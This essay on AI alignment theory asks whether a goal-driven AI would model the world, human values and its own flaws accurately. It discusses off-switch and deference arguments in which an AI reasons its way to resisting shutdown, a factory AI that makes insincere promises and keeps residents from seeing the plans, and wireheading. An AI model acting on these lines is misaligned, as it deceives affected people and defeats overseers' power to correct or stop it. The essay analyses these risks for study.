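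This is the clearest case of failure to learn, because KataGo lost games through the fault, and people knew about it and trained KataGo specifically to remove it. KataGo doesn't examine its own structure for vulnerabilities, as Omohundro's self-improving AI would, but researchers searched for them instead, and finding one didn't give them a lasting repair.

### Why language models know so much

Large language models seem to contradict the idea of selective accuracy. They can often give a chess grandmaster's birthplace, although they have no use for it. They learn such facts during *pretraining*, in which a network is trained to predict each next token in an enormous amount of text. Developers usually grade the predictions with the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, so the network gets the best score on average by giving every possible token its true probability.

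The training penalty for predicting text badly doesn't depend on whether the facts in the text are useful. A sentence about Capablanca's birthplace counts in the same way as one about the price of steel. Language models therefore know about a wide range of subjects because people have written about them. This breadth isn't evidence that agents seek broad knowledge to achieve their goals, and it can't show that an agent that had learned only by pursuing a goal would know as much.

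Pretraining also leaves blind spots. The taxi and orbit networks, which learned by predicting sequences too, did badly where their data was thin or the task changed. A fact that appears in few documents contributes little to a language model's loss. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that the diversity of a system's training data limits how well it can generalise about the physical world. The team points out that some of the most important events, such as rare failures that threaten safety, may never appear in a fixed dataset.

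Companies now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which rewards models for solving problems and completing tasks. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, observes that an agent's own experience makes its world model more accurate about the situations that matter for its decisions. In MuZero, this kind of learning produced a model that was good in familiar situations but poor in others. A language model starts with much broader knowledge, which reinforcement learning might preserve or erode.

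Experiments from 2025 give some support to both possibilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on problems in areas such as mathematics and programming. The models did better after reinforcement learning when given one attempt at each problem, but the original models solved more of the problems when given a very large number of attempts. Reinforcement learning made good answers more likely but reduced the variety of problems the models could solve.

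Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reported in *ProRL* that longer training on more varied tasks let a model solve some problems that the original model failed on every attempt. So the narrowing may depend on how developers train the model.

Neither experiment directly measured whether the models forgot facts. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) came closer in *RL's Razor*, where they taught models a new task either by reinforcement learning or by having them imitate correct examples. The models did about equally well at the new task, but those that learned by reinforcement kept more of their earlier abilities. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so it tends to find a solution that changes the model's behaviour relatively little.

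These results suggest that reinforcement learning can change which answers a model gives without erasing most of what it learned in pretraining. The models in these experiments were mostly small by current standards, and much longer training might have a different effect. An AI that begins as a language model could still have a far broader world model than its goals require. It would also inherit gaps and mistakes from pretraining, and reinforcement learning would push it to correct them only where they affected its reward.

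## Would it model human values accurately?

People probably care more about whether a powerful AI understands human values than about anything else it might get wrong. The phrase can mean any of four things:

- what people will do
- what they say they want
- what they would endorse on reflection, after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over
- what is in fact good

All four can differ for a single person. Ruth lives by the river where the company's AI may build its factory. She tells a surveyor that she wants the factory, because her son needs a job. But she will sign a petition against it when her neighbours bring it to her door, because she hates to refuse them. If she spent a year studying the plans, she would decide that her son could find work elsewhere and that she'd rather have a clean river. And perhaps it would be best for her to move to the coast and live with her sister,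 though she would never conclude this however long she thought.

Some philosophers would shorten the list, because they think that what is good for Ruth is simply what she would endorse under ideal conditions, or that there are no facts about goodness for an AI to get wrong. Researchers often don't say which meaning they intend. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on giving AI human values, found that most of them never define values and rely heavily on "preferences" instead.

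### What an indifferent AI needs to know

If the petition could close the factory, an AI that cares only about the factory's output needs to know whether Ruth will sign. As long as people can help or hinder the AI as workers, customers, voters or judges, it needs to predict what they will do.

The AI can also use what people say. Ruth's answer to the surveyor is evidence about what she will do, though poor evidence in her case. If the town council counts survey responses, the AI also gains by predicting Ruth's, even though she won't act on it.

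What Ruth would endorse on reflection matters much less to the AI. She may change her mind if a campaigner sends her the plans, but the AI then needs to know what she will think after an evening of reading, which may be very different from what she would think after a year of study. The AI has more reason to work out what well-informed residents would want if the town holds long, careful public inquiries. It could also avoid having to predict Ruth's response to the plans by preventing her from seeing them.

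What is actually good for people matters to this AI only through its effects. If dust from the factory makes residents ill, they may miss work or sue, so the AI has a reason to predict illness, absences and lawsuits. But it gains nothing from also believing that illness is bad for them.

A defender of broad accuracy could reply that people usually do what is good for them, so an AI that predicts their behaviour will have a rough idea of the rest. That's true in ordinary cases. For example, Ruth won't drink bleach, she would say that she doesn't want to, and she'd be right. An AI that treated all four meanings as one would go wrong only where the meanings differ, as they do for Ruth and the factory.

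### One habit, several explanations

It might seem that a clever enough AI could watch what people do and deduce what they want. But imagine a woman who always picks tea when someone offers her tea or coffee. At least three explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she picks |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | She picks what she wants most | Tea |
| Coffee | She picks what she wants least | Tea |
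| Neither | She picks tea whatever she wants | Tea |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the same problem arises for everything a person does. They divided a person into two parts. The *reward function* gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much the person wants it. The *planner* is whatever turns those wants into choices, including all the person's reasoning and biases. A planner and a reward function fit a person if together they produce what that person does.

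Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the AI already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Even then, every possible reward function fits, because some planner always turns it into the person's behaviour. A planner that ignores the reward function and does what the person does is enough to prove this.

An AI that tried to help such a person could do very badly. Suppose the drink the woman likes is worth 1 to her and the other is worth −1. If the AI serves tea and she likes coffee, she gets −1 instead of 1, so the AI's regret is 2, the maximum possible. If it tosses a coin, its average regret is 1 whichever drink she likes, and no other rule has a smaller worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann used an earlier theorem to show that, in general, whatever the AI does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the maximum.

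Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit the same data, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of it. Any planner and reward function that fit the woman's behaviour also determine it, so a description of them can't be much shorter than a description of her behaviour. Each explanation in the table needs little more than that, because a programmer could take the description of her behaviour and add a short instruction, such as "she wants whatever she does" or "ignore what she wants". These empty explanations are therefore among the simplest that fit.

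Favoring simpler explanations also can't rule out an account that gets a person's wants exactly backwards. If a sensible account of someone's wants and reasoning fits their behavior, so does an account that reverses both, and the program for it needs only two extra minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjectured, but couldn't prove, that the sensible account is more complicated than the empty ones. They argued that a sensible account has to include a lot of detail about human error. For example, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, can change how much they will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and one person may change their mind if a researcher asks the questions in a different order. All of these results depend on a reasonable choice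 of programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible account is a single character.

People can judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share some *normative assumptions*, which nobody can learn by observation alone. One such assumption might be that a person who groans after a choice probably regrets it.

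An AI that only wants to predict the woman gains nothing by choosing between the explanations, since they all predict tea. It may still find it convenient to describe her in terms of wants, because a list of wants is often much shorter than a list of everything a person would do. But the reversed list is about as short and predicts exactly as well, including in situations nobody has seen yet.

The explanations would predict different behavior if someone could improve the woman's reasoning without changing what she wants. She would keep drinking tea if she liked it, and switch if she liked coffee. So an AI that planned to change how people think would have a reason to investigate which explanation is right, though it would need a normative assumption to tell an improvement in her reasoning from a change in her wants.

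The theorem doesn't show that a real AI would be puzzled by tea-drinkers. An AI that has read millions of letters, novels and quarrels has seen people apply their shared assumptions to one another, and it can learn to predict which explanation they would give. What people would say the woman wants is usually a good guide to what she does want, but the AI would be relying on their assumptions, which its observations can't confirm.

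### Caring about things nobody sees

Even an AI that wanted to give Ruth what she values would have trouble working out what that is. John Wentworth described the difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. People's values mostly concern *latent variables*, things they infer and can't observe directly. Ruth wants her son to be happy. She sees only his smile, and if he were faking it, she wouldn't have what she wants.

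Some of these values don't affect behaviour. Wentworth points out that a man may care about the happiness of strangers his actions will never affect. His choices can't reveal how much he cares, because they don't depend on it. An AI that studies people only to predict what they do therefore has no evidence of this value and no use for it.

Other values concern things that may not exist. Someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts wants ghosts to be happy in reality, and it isn't clear what an AI should do for this person if there are no ghosts. If the AI adopts people's picture of the world, it will share their mistakes and predict badly, but its own, better picture may not include some of the things they value.

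Suppose the residents want the river to stay "alive", and the AI models the river as the concentrations of a hundred chemicals. To predict complaints, the AI needs to know which changes people will notice, such as foam, a bad smell or dead fish. It could prevent all of those and still discharge a colourless poison. In an example from Wentworth, an AI shows a man pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. He gives a low rank to worlds where mass graves appear in the news, and the AI concludes that he prefers mass killings to stay out of the news.

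Wentworth doesn't think every human concept has this problem. Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and knowing about one tree helps predict others, so even an alien intelligence would probably notice them. By the same reasoning, an AI that runs a factory would probably have some concept of a sick worker. Whether it would have a concept of an insulted worker depends on whether insults affect the work.

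A comment on Wentworth's essay suggests that the AI learn from how people handle such cases. People often revise their values when something they cared about turns out not to be real, and the AI could try to make the revisions they would endorse. But an AI with an unrelated goal has little reason to find out what people would endorse on reflection. A follow-up essay, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, adds that even a perfect model of human judgement wouldn't be enough. An AI that used it to search for the best option would find the one that looks best to people, which may not be the best one.

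### Knowing and caring

In 2013, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned about the dangers of AI, argued that a superintelligent AI would know what its makers want but wouldn't care. He was answering people who argue that superintelligence would be safe because it couldn't misunderstand its makers. The programmers have to give the AI its goal before it is clever enough to understand them. By the time it can work out what they meant, it is already pursuing what they wrote, and it has no reason to change. They could tell it at the start to do what they meant, but they would first have to define that instruction exactly, despite their limited understanding of their own values.

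Ten years later, large language models could answer everyday moral questions sensibly. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument*, argued that MIRI's researchers should therefore expect it to be easier to give AI good goals. He separated three achievements:

- The AI understands human values.
- People can get the AI to tell them reliably how good or bad any outcome would be.
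- The AI cares about bringing good outcomes about.

Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, but he thought its researchers had also expected that getting a usable statement of those values would be hard. As evidence, he cited a 2017 talk in which MIRI's Nate Soares discussed the story of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which follows an order to fill a cauldron so literally that it floods the room. Soares had called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. GPT-4, by contrast, usually did what people meant. Barnett judged that it could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, though he didn't claim that it cared about good outcomes.

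Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, replied that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He thinks the complexity of human values matters because someone has to get all of it into the AI's preferences, and having it in the AI's predictions doesn't achieve this.

Others suggested that if a language model already knows what people value, programmers could write a short instruction telling a more powerful AI to ask the language model what is good. One critic answered that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up is just as short, and nobody thinks it would make an AI safe. A defender of the proposal replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model inside the AI could have access to all of the AI's information.

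Both sides agree that a very capable AI could predict human approval, and that this ability alone would not make it care. Soares recalled people arguing that an AI could read Wikipedia, watch some humans and figure out "what it needs to" about value. That is plausible, but how much it needs to figure out depends on what it wants. An AI that cares about Ruth has a reason to find out what she would endorse on reflection and what is good for her, whereas an AI that cares about output may need only to predict whether she will sign. So an indifferent genie might know what people will do and say but never learn the rest.

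Barnett's standard was the judgement of an average person. He thought values refined by ideal reflection were something to aim for in the best case, but not necessary for avoiding catastrophe. If he is right, a human-level understanding of what is good might be enough for safety. But an AI would have to get that understanding from its training or from a goal that concerns people, because an unrelated goal would give it little reason to learn what is good.

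### An AI that has to ask what its goal means

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) argued that even an AI built to make paperclips might need to understand people in depth, because the goal "make as many paperclips as possible" is very vague. It doesn't specify whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that could never hold paper because the AI has turned all the paper into more clips. Nobody could settle every such case in advance, so the AI would have to learn the answers.

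It is hard to see how anything could learn a final goal. If an AI has a reason to change its goal, that reason seems to come from some deeper goal, which must have been its final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the AI hasn't learned anything. Petersen called this Hume's dilemma, after the philosopher David Hume.

He proposed that an agent can make a vague goal more precise by looking for *coherence*, a good fit between its possible goals and everything it believes. For example, a goal that both requires and forbids 20-nanometre clips is incoherent, and so is a goal of making clips from a material the AI knows doesn't exist.

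Petersen then argued that this search would lead the AI to other people's goals. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves, and for software, which can copy and rewrite itself, there may be no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. If the AI expects its descendants to carry on its goals, it should see itself as carrying on the goals of its human designers. It would therefore ask why they wanted paperclips and conclude that they wanted useful ones. Its designers also inherited goals from other people, and no sharp line separates their goals from everyone else's. The AI would end up trying to reconcile the goals of all creatures, which Petersen thought was plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

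If Petersen is right, an AI with a complex goal would need to know why its designers wanted what they wanted, what everyone else wants, and how all these goals would fit together once someone had resolved the conflicts. Without this knowledge, which is close to knowing what everyone would endorse on reflection, the AI couldn't tell what it is supposed to do.

Petersen put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at only about 30%. He accepted that his argument doesn't apply to simple goals. If programmers could specify a paperclip's exact alloy, shape and size, the AI would have nothing left to learn about its goal, and "we would still be in serious trouble".

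Even 30% seems too high. Coherence rules out contradictory goals, but it allows a goal that counts every tiny, useless clip, and an AI could adopt that goal because such clips are the easiest to make. An AI could also know its predecessor's goals without sharing them, just as an heir may understand exactly why his grandfather founded the family firm and still sell it. Software copies may blur the line between one AI and the next, but the AI could easily tell itself apart from its human designers. The argument does show that an AI has a much stronger reason to understand people if it is unsure of its own goal and looks to them for the answer than if it takes its goal as settled.

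### What the tests measure

Researchers have tested language models on several parts of this knowledge, though none of their tests covers all four meanings of "human values".

Language models have succeeded most clearly at predicting what people say is appropriate. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview, made by combining 37 behaviours with 15 situations. 555 Americans had rated how appropriate the behaviour was from 0 to 9, and language models were asked to predict the average ratings. GPT-4.5 came closer to the averages than any of the human raters. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of them, GPT-5 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 96.0%.

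The comparison favours the models, because they were predicting the average while the people were giving their own ratings. The models also made similar mistakes to one another, so asking a second model may not reveal the first one's errors. Some of GPT-4.5's errors were large. For example, it predicted 3.02 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.72.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) examined whether models distinguish what people do from what is right. The researchers described someone who witnesses a crime, and varied how serious the crime was and how close the witness was to the criminal. They asked six language models whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would. Each model typically said that reporting was right more than 90% of the time. The models predicted that people would report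 far fewer crimes, especially when the criminal was a friend or relative. Their predictions of their own behavior were closer to their judgments of what is right.

The models gave separate answers for conduct and for morality. But the experiment mainly compared the models' answers with one another, so it is weak evidence that they predict real witnesses accurately.

Tests of moral reasoning have produced more mixed results. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, hid the morally important features of a situation among irrelevant details, and several models were significantly worse than people at finding them. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion from 1,000 cases with distracting details. It tested whether a model picked out the same features with and without those details, so a model that overlooked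 the same important feature both times could do well.

The most encouraging result comes from *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026). The paper used moral dilemmas for which professional philosophers had written marking schemes listing the points a good answer should cover. Leading models scored 68–72% on free-form answers to 100 of these dilemmas. When asked to write their own marking schemes, the models captured 83.6–89.0% of what the philosophers had listed, so they could evidently identify more of the relevant points than they included in their answers.

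The models' marking schemes also included many points that the philosophers had left out. Across 11 models, points found only in a model's scheme outnumbered points found only in a philosopher's by 2.26 to 1. But GPT-5.4 helped to identify which points were unique, and its own schemes had the highest ratio, 4.44 to 1.

The small model Llama 3.1 8B captured 86.2% of the philosophers' points, more than the far stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its free-form answers scored only 53.5%, so listing considerations may be much easier than weighing them. Of these tests, this one comes closest to measuring what people would endorse on reflection, since philosophers think about moral problems for a living, but it still measures agreement with what a few of them wrote.

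Good answers can also come from a shallow grasp of the subject. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses the "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) looked for the parts of 14 models that handle morality. Among attention heads, which carry information between words, those chosen for their response to moral norms were no more specialized than those chosen for their response to other norms. Features, which are patterns of activity inside a model, did set moral examples apart as a distinct class in 12 of 14 sets when the sentence contained a moral cue word, but in only 3 sets when it didn't. Individual neurons chosen for a moral difference seemed to respond more to harm, whether to the person acting or to someone else, than to any moral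 standard. These results don't prove that the models lack moral concepts, which could be stored in a way that the method can't detect.

No test measures knowledge of what is actually good, because whoever graded it would first have to know the answers. These models also learned about morality the same way they learned the birthplaces of chess grandmasters, from human writing and not by pursuing a goal.

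### Persuasion without concern

An AI can be very good at influencing people while having only a vague idea of what is good for them. Suppose a company's AI is trying to stop Ruth from signing a petition against a new factory. It needs to know what would change her mind, and it may discover that promising her son a job would work. If she can't find out whether the promise was sincere until the factory is running, a promise the AI will keep and one it will break are equally useful for stopping her.

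The AI might sort the residents into those who will object and those who won't. The second group would include people who have studied the plans and are content, people who have never heard about the poison in the river, and people the AI has talked out of their doubts. This coarse model may be enough to predict objections. Finer distinctions would help the AI if the people who don't know about the poison might find out and object. But the better the AI is at persuasion, the less of a problem those objections would be, so being persuasive could reduce its need to understand people.

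If this AI had started out as a language model, it could probably give a thoughtful answer about whether the factory was good for Ruth, because people have written a great deal about jobs, rivers and family. Its answer would be less reliable for something new, such as a drug that everybody enjoys and nobody regrets yet. It would have no written accounts of regret to learn from, and an AI that only wanted to sell the drug would have no reason to look into whether people would come to regret it unless that might affect sales.

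## Would it know its own flaws?

An AI that plans to rewrite its own software has a good reason to study that software first. Omohundro argued that such changes are risky because their effects last. A faster way to learn improves the AI's performance from then on, but a careless edit that alters its goal will make it spend its whole future working for something it doesn't now want. In his example, an agent that loves books ends up burning them. He concluded that virtually every such system would have a strong drive to model itself very carefully.

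This includes finding out exactly what its goal is. Designers may leave an AI's goal implicit in a complicated algorithm. If its later versions will also rewrite themselves, the AI has to state the goal clearly enough for them to preserve it.

An AI that never expects to change itself has less reason to look for its own flaws. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear the more capable system that resulted, much as people have reason to fear more capable AI. If he is right, some AIs would leave their software alone, and Omohundro's argument would give them little reason to study it. But an AI that declines to edit itself because it can't predict the result already knows one of its important limits.

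### Errors of skill and errors in the goal

Suppose the company's AI always underestimates how long concrete takes to set in winter. Its factories open late and output falls, so an AI that cares only about output has a strong reason to find the fault. To find it, the AI has to notice the delays and trace them to its own estimates. It may fail if nobody reports how the building work went, or if every delay has another plausible cause, such as a late steel delivery.

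Suppose the owners wanted steel beams that people could build with, but gave the AI the goal of making as many beams as possible, and it makes millions of brittle ones. The owners see a serious flaw, but nothing is wrong by the standard of the AI's goal, and correcting that goal would mean fewer beams. Even if the AI examined its utility function in perfect detail, it would only confirm that it is doing exactly what the function rewards. It might know that its owners consider this a flaw, but it would have no reason of its own to fix it.

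An error of skill can also go unnoticed if it harms only something the goal leaves out, such as residents who have no influence over the factory.

### Giving an AI a reason to doubt its goal

Engineers could instead build an AI to serve a person's interests, leave it uncertain what those interests are, and have it treat the person's behaviour as evidence. The AI would then have a reason to find its mistakes about what the person wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analysed a simple case with one robot and one person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person allow it or switch the robot off.

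Suppose the robot's plan has a 0.7 probability of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.3 probability of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows whether the plan is good, she allows it when it is and stops it when it isn't. Letting her decide is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 on average, so the robot gains 3 by deferring to her rather than acting at once.

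The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's credence that the plan is good | Act at once | Let the person decide | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this follows the same reasoning as the theorem that free information never lowers expected utility. The robot can learn from the person's decision whether its plan is good, but a robot that is already certain gains nothing from that information.

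People also make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad, then deferring in this example is worth 7 − 10*e*, which is more than 4 only if *e* is below 0.3. If the robot's credence that the plan is good is 0.99, it gains by deferring only if *e* is below 0.01. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the robot should defer only to someone less likely to be wrong than it believes itself to be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off-switch.

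A robot that is too sure of itself will be hard to correct. Engineers can't solve this by making it doubt everything, because a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants chooses worse plans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this excess uncertainty does more harm when the robot has more plans to choose from.

A very small chance that a person's answer is misleading can stop an AI from asking. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant that is 90% sure its owner would like a certain hotel. Because she has much more to gain than to lose, asking her first has an expected value of 40.5, only slightly more than the 40 from booking at once. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer won't reflect what she wants, the assistant does better to book without asking. The chance would easily exceed that for Ruth, who tells a surveyor that she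 wants the factory and then signs a petition against it. Designers could make an AI assume that people's answers are never misleading, but it would then be bad at predicting people.

Knowing its own flaws can even give an AI a reason to turn down free information. As Neth points out, the theorem about free information assumes that an agent is certain it will update its credences correctly. An AI that understood how it worked would know that it might not. In the original choice between the river and the hill, a free survey raises the expected yield from 70 to 75. If the AI read the survey backwards, it would build by the river when residents object and on the hill when they don't, for an average of 35. If it thinks the chance of this is more than one in eight, skipping the survey gives it a higher expected yield.

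### When there is nothing left to learn

A robot that doubts its goal can also refuse to be switched off, find out what people want, and then act on the answer. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an essay from Yudkowsky's organisation MIRI, argues that this would usually be the better option for a sufficiently capable AI.

In the example with a credence of 0.7, a robot that can study people until it knows whether its plan is good gets 7 on average, the same as if it defers. Suppose it has a second plan, worth 5 whenever the first is bad. Studying people first then gets it 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5 on average, while deferring still gets it 7, because a person who rejects the first plan switches the robot off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the robot in their model can learn about its goal only from the person's decision, and that a robot with other sources might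 disable its off-switch, use those sources and then decide.

An AI that expects to learn later what people want has a reason to resist shutdown now. Arbital also considers designing the AI to believe that it can't learn this by watching people. But that belief would remove its reason to defer, which is that what people do depends on what is good for them.

None of this would matter if the AI always learned the right goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It doesn't know the colour, so people hope it will let them switch it off and take control. Instead, it asks them for the colour, and once they answer "red", it has no further use for them. The AI was uncertain about the colour but not about whether to make paperclips, which was the part of its goal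 that was wrong.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, replied that an AI could become certain of such a terrible goal only if its designers had given the true goal a probability of zero. If it had a goal that was very slightly wrong, people might still get 99.9% of the possible benefit. He also argued that people might object to the AI staying switched on to observe them, for instance if it uses scarce resources. Unless the AI is certain that observing is harmless, it has a reason to ask permission for that too.

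Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when it no longer expects further evidence to be worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. It then does whatever scores best on average across the goals it still thinks possible. He expects the result to be disastrous under any learning rule anyone now knows how to write down. He agreed that a perfect rule would produce an AI with good goals, but even that AI wouldn't let people correct it.

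According to Astral Codex Ten, the dispute is about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of what humans want and never be able to correct it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem suggests that it could. An AI with the wrong assumptions about how people choose could watch them forever without raising the probability it gives to their true goal, even if that probability started above zero.

Russell's point about asking permission has some merit, but an AI that is 99% sure observing is harmless may have little reason to ask people who are wrong more than 1% of the time. This objection applies mainly to an AI that has finished learning or expects to. An AI that still has a lot to learn from its overseers has more reason to accept correction than one with a fixed goal. Yudkowsky asserted, but didn't prove, that every learning rule we can write down leads to disaster.

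### Would an AI gain by overrating itself?

Johnson and Fowler (2009) argued in *The Evolution of Overconfidence* that a false belief about oneself can be an advantage. In their model, two rivals each decide whether to claim a prize. If only one claims it, that rival gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger wins the prize. Each claims the prize only if it thinks it is the stronger. Each misjudges the other's strength by a fixed amount, and is equally likely to guess too high or too low.

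Overconfident individuals take over the population whenever the prize is worth more than 1.5 times the cost of a fight. When the prize is worth less than a third of that cost, a population of underconfident individuals is stable. In a more realistic version with errors of varying size, overconfidence prevails whenever the prize is worth more than about 0.7 times the cost. Accurate self-assessment survives in that version only if prize and cost are perfectly balanced.

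To see why overconfidence pays, suppose that the company's AI and an overconfident rival both want a mine worth 20 units, and that a fight costs each side 10. The AI's estimate makes the rival slightly stronger, but the estimate is off by a fixed amount in one direction or the other. If the AI claims the mine, there are four equally likely cases:

- In two of them the rival really is stronger. It also claims the mine, and the AI loses the fight and 10 units.
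- In one the AI is stronger but the rival doesn't realise it. They fight, and the AI gains 20 − 10 = 10.
- In one the AI is stronger and the rival overestimates it, so the rival stays away and the AI gains 20.

The average gain is 2.5 units. An AI with an accurate view of itself would still walk away if it followed the rule "claim only if you think you're stronger", and overconfidence makes up for that bad rule. An AI that calculated expected utility would claim the mine even though it knew it might well lose the fight. Its average gain is positive exactly when the prize is worth more than 1.5 times the cost, the same threshold at which overconfidence takes over in the simpler model.

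Johnson and Fowler accept that individuals who correctly estimated their chances, and were willing enough to take risks, would behave in the same way as overconfident ones. They argue that evolution may have favoured overconfidence because it takes less thought. That advantage would matter much less to an AI that can do the calculation in a fraction of a second. A false belief could also harm the AI's other decisions. For example, it might buy too little insurance because it overrated its strength.

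Overconfidence might still help an AI bluff if rivals could read its beliefs. Johnson and Fowler's model doesn't include bluffing, but they mention the biologist Robert Trivers's suggestion that people hide the truth from themselves to hide it better from others. An AI could get a similar effect without a false belief. Omohundro describes an agent that gives itself a real desire to retaliate and shows it to rivals so they leave it alone.

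These arguments are about an AI that chooses its own beliefs. A training algorithm might still produce an overconfident AI, because it reinforces whatever works, even if the beliefs behind it are false. If prizes were large and a network had learned to claim them only when it judged itself stronger, further training could make it overrate itself before it learned a better rule.

### Falsifying the score

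An AI's goal can also give it a reason to cut itself off from the truth. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau (2011) imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent change what it observes. They showed that an agent whose only goal is to maximise the reward signal it receives would choose to falsify its own inputs.

Omohundro gives a simpler case, in which the chess robot counts its wins in an internal register. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can simply increase the number without playing chess. Researchers call this *wireheading*, after experiments in which rats with wires in the pleasure centres of their brains pressed a button for stimulation and refused food. A false count would not help a robot whose goal is to win actual games.

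The robot that changes its register doesn't have to deceive itself. It may know that it hasn't won a game in years, and it must understand its own software accurately to make the change. It also has a reason to keep track of anything that could interfere with the register, such as a power cut or an engineer. But it no longer has any reason to know about chess. As with the brittle beams, its designers would say that it had malfunctioned, even though it has succeeded by its own goal.

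### How well do language models know their limits?

An AI with almost any goal should benefit from knowing how likely it is to succeed at a task, and recent experiments have tested whether language models know this. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. The researchers then gave each proposed solution to another agent running on the same model and asked it how likely the solution was to work. This second agent could read the program but couldn't run the tests.

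| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The models were also bad at telling their successes from their failures. Given one solution that worked and one that didn't, GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates favored the working one 58% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5's 55% and Gemini 3 Pro's 51%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Estimates made before anyone had attempted the task were slightly better, perhaps because a plausible solution raises confidence even when it is wrong, but with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

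An agent can be wrong about how often it fails, or about which of its attempts will fail. The first error is much easier to correct. When Kaddour and colleagues used the actual results to rescale GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates, the average gap between its stated confidence and its success rate fell from 42 percentage points to 1. But rescaling doesn't show which solutions are bad. Telling the models to search for bugs also lowered their confidence, but GPT-5.2-Codex's fell about equally for good and bad solutions. The other two models' confidence fell more for bad solutions, though this could be due to chance.

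Watching an attempt unfold didn't help much either. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three-quarters of the way through, but it fell about as much on attempts that succeeded as on those that failed. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found the opposite problem, overconfidence, in other long tasks. Average confidence was 77% at the halfway point, but only 31% of attempts succeeded.

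More capable models may be less overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models predicted their success at tasks on a computer terminal before starting them. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13–15 percentage points, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38–41. But *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that newer and larger models generally weren't better at telling which tasks they would succeed at, although Claude models showed some improvement.

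Barkan and colleagues also tested how the models used their estimates of their own chances of success. The models' decisions were roughly rational given those estimates, but they chose badly because the estimates were too optimistic. More accurate estimates would have helped them, so this isn't rational neglect. After seeing some of their own failures, some models became less overconfident and made significantly better decisions, but others didn't, even with that evidence.

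There is less evidence about whether models can report what is happening inside them. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) reviews research suggesting that models can partly monitor their own internal activity. In one study it describes, 16 models from eight laboratories failed at the part of the test that required them to combine what they knew about their separate abilities, and they often didn't update their view of themselves after feedback. Upreti and colleagues conclude that a model can have information about its own reliability and not use it when choosing what to do.

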